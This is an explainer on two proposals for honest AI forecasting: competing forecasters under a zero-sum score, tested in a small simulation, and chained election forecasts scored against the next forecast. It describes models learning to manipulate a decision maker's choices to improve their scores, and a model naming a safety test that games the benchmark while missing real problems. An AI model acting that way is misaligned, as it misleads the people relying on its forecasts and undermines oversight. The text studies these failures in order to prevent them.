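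Suppose both forecasters falsely say the risk with extra care is 95%. The hospital withholds the care, both are equally accurate about what follows, and both score zero. If either switches to the true figure of 20%, the patient gets extra care, and the forecaster still saying 95% has an expected squared error 0.5625 higher. The honest forecaster gains that amount and the other loses it. A forecaster also can't gain by making a bad action look good. If it claims a 5% risk without extra care, the hospital withholds the care, and a rival that said 90% gets the better score.

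Hudson proves that when two or more forecasters know the true probabilities, honesty is an equilibrium, and the hospital takes its preferred action in every equilibrium. The proof starts from the fact that every forecaster expects a reward of zero in equilibrium. If a false forecast determined the hospital's choice, some forecaster could expect a positive reward by telling the truth, so the forecasts would not be in equilibrium. A forecaster gains nothing by moving the hospital towards more predictable outcomes, because this raises its rivals' scores just as much.

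Forecasts for actions that the hospital doesn't take have a weaker guarantee. Honesty never lowers a forecaster's score there, but moderate errors may not lower it either. Hudson also proves that any scoring rule that gives the main guarantee, and treats all outcomes alike and all forecasters alike, must have this zero-sum form. Ordinary training is therefore unlikely to produce the incentive by accident.

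For the threshold bank, a regulator could treat each possible announcement as an action and privately ask two forecasters how likely failure would be after each one. They would answer 0.02 for an announcement of 0.02 and 0.70 for an announcement of 0.70. The regulator could then announce 0.02, so people would choose between the fixed points instead of letting a base prediction or an accuracy score determine the choice. With many possible announcements, the regulator could narrow them down by repeatedly comparing one half of the remaining options with the other, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 options.

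Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training allowed models to learn to improve their scores by influencing the simulated decision maker's choice of action. Without competition, the models became very accurate about whichever action the decision maker chose, but their accuracy across all actions rose early and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With competition, both accuracy and results kept improving. Competition also removed manipulation that a model had already learned. It worked best when the two forecasts came from slightly different versions of the model, and it worked better than simply removing the incentive to manipulate.

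The theorem assumes that all forecasters have the same information, and Hudson lists relaxing this as future work. Copies of one language model nearly meet this condition, but the proof also treats the rival's forecast as fixed while a forecaster considers changing its own. If a model instead treats its rival as a copy that will always give the same answer, its expected reward is zero whatever it forecasts, so it has no incentive to be honest. The simulation's training method also held the rival's forecast fixed, so the experiments don't test this case.

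### Forecasting the next forecast

Arun describes a chain of election forecasts that ends at an observed fact, intended for a model that optimizes only for rewards it will receive soon. Grading a three-month forecast immediately gives such a model an incentive to make it look impressive rather than accurate, but if developers wait for the election, the reward comes too late to influence it. A comment on the forum post *higher order forecasts* describes a similar "chained" forecast as a way to motivate human forecasters who would otherwise wait decades for a result.

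Suppose the model gives a candidate a 50% chance in August, 56% in September and 62% in October, and the candidate wins in November. In September, developers score the August forecast against the new one, and the squared error is (0.50 − 0.56)² = 0.0036. In October, they score the September forecast against October's, and the error is again 0.0036. In November, they score the October forecast against the election result, and the error is (0.62 − 1)² = 0.1444. Developers can score each forecast within a month, but they compare only October's with the actual result.

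The incentive for honesty starts with the forecast closest to the result and extends back to the earlier ones. The October model does best by reporting the most accurate estimate it can make of the candidate's chances. The September model predicts this, so its best guess at the October forecast is its own estimate of those chances, and the same applies to the August model. Arun suggests explaining this reasoning in the question.

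The method closely resembles temporal difference learning, which trains a system to estimate the value of its current situation from its estimate for the next one. The update is

*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + *α*[*r* + *γV*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)]

where *V*(*s*) is the estimate for the current situation *s*, *V*(*s*′) is the estimate for the next situation, *r* is any reward in between, *γ* discounts later rewards and *α* sets the size of the correction. For the election, *V*(*s*) is August's forecast and *V*(*s*′) is September's. There is no election result in between, so *r* is 0, and *γ* is 1. With *α* = 0.5, the update moves August's forecast from 0.50 to 0.53. Temporal difference learning uses such corrections to teach a system to make better estimates. Here the main aim is to give a capable model a reason to report what it already expects, and Arun hopes that the method might work even before any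 training.

A bias that all the models share can grow along the chain. For example, every model may be slightly biased towards high probabilities and account for the same bias in later models. A model that predicts the next forecast will be *t* then gives the forecast *p* that maximises its expected score plus a bonus *cp*, where *c* is the strength of the bias. Arun notes that the bias then grows linearly along the chain under squared error and exponentially under the logarithmic score.

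Under squared error, the model maximises −(*p* − *t*)² + *cp*, so its best forecast is

*p* = *t* + *c*/2

Each step adds the same amount. Under the logarithmic score, the model maximises *t* log *p* + (1 − *t*) log(1 − *p*) + *cp*, which gives

*p* = *t* + *cp*(1 − *p*)

When *p* is small, this is close to *p* = *t*/(1 − *c*), so each step multiplies the forecast by about the same factor. The difference arises because the logarithmic score penalises a given error less when the forecast is closer to one half.

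Suppose an outsider has a 1% chance of winning the election. The table uses *c* = 0.02 for squared error and *c* = 0.5 for the logarithmic score, so that the last forecast before the election is about 0.02 in both cases.

| Forecasts left before the result | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.050 | 0.060 | 0.070 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.020 | 0.038 | 0.071 | 0.125 | 0.208 | 0.316 |

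The growth under the logarithmic score must eventually slow because a probability can't exceed 1. Some biases also don't compound. For example, a bias that only makes the model's forecast of the final result more optimistic is added once. Arun also expects training to correct a compounding bias, because it makes each forecast differ from the next and so lowers its score. The proposal includes no experiments, so it is unknown how quickly training would correct the bias.

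The design also depends on developers controlling the rewards until the end. If the model expects other AI systems to control them by then, it has a reason to predict whatever those systems would reward. The model must also expect developers to carry out the later steps. Finally, the design needs a result that developers can measure properly. Otherwise, a model asked which safety test will work best might name the one it expects to do well on the developers' benchmark, even if that test would miss real problems.

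A truncated simulation starts from an assumed base, and the calculation can't show whether that assumption was reasonable. In the forecasting chain, the base is a fact, the election result, though nobody knows it in August. The August model still relies on its prior beliefs about elections, but if they are wrong, later forecasts and finally the result will show it.

This advantage depends on the forecasts having little effect on the result. Arun describes AI companies that ask a model whether their competitors will remain cautious. The model predicts that they will speed up, each company reads this and decides waiting is too risky, and the forecast comes true. At the threshold bank, a chain of forecasts that ended in a published 0.70 would likewise cause the run it predicted, and the observed failures would confirm the forecast.
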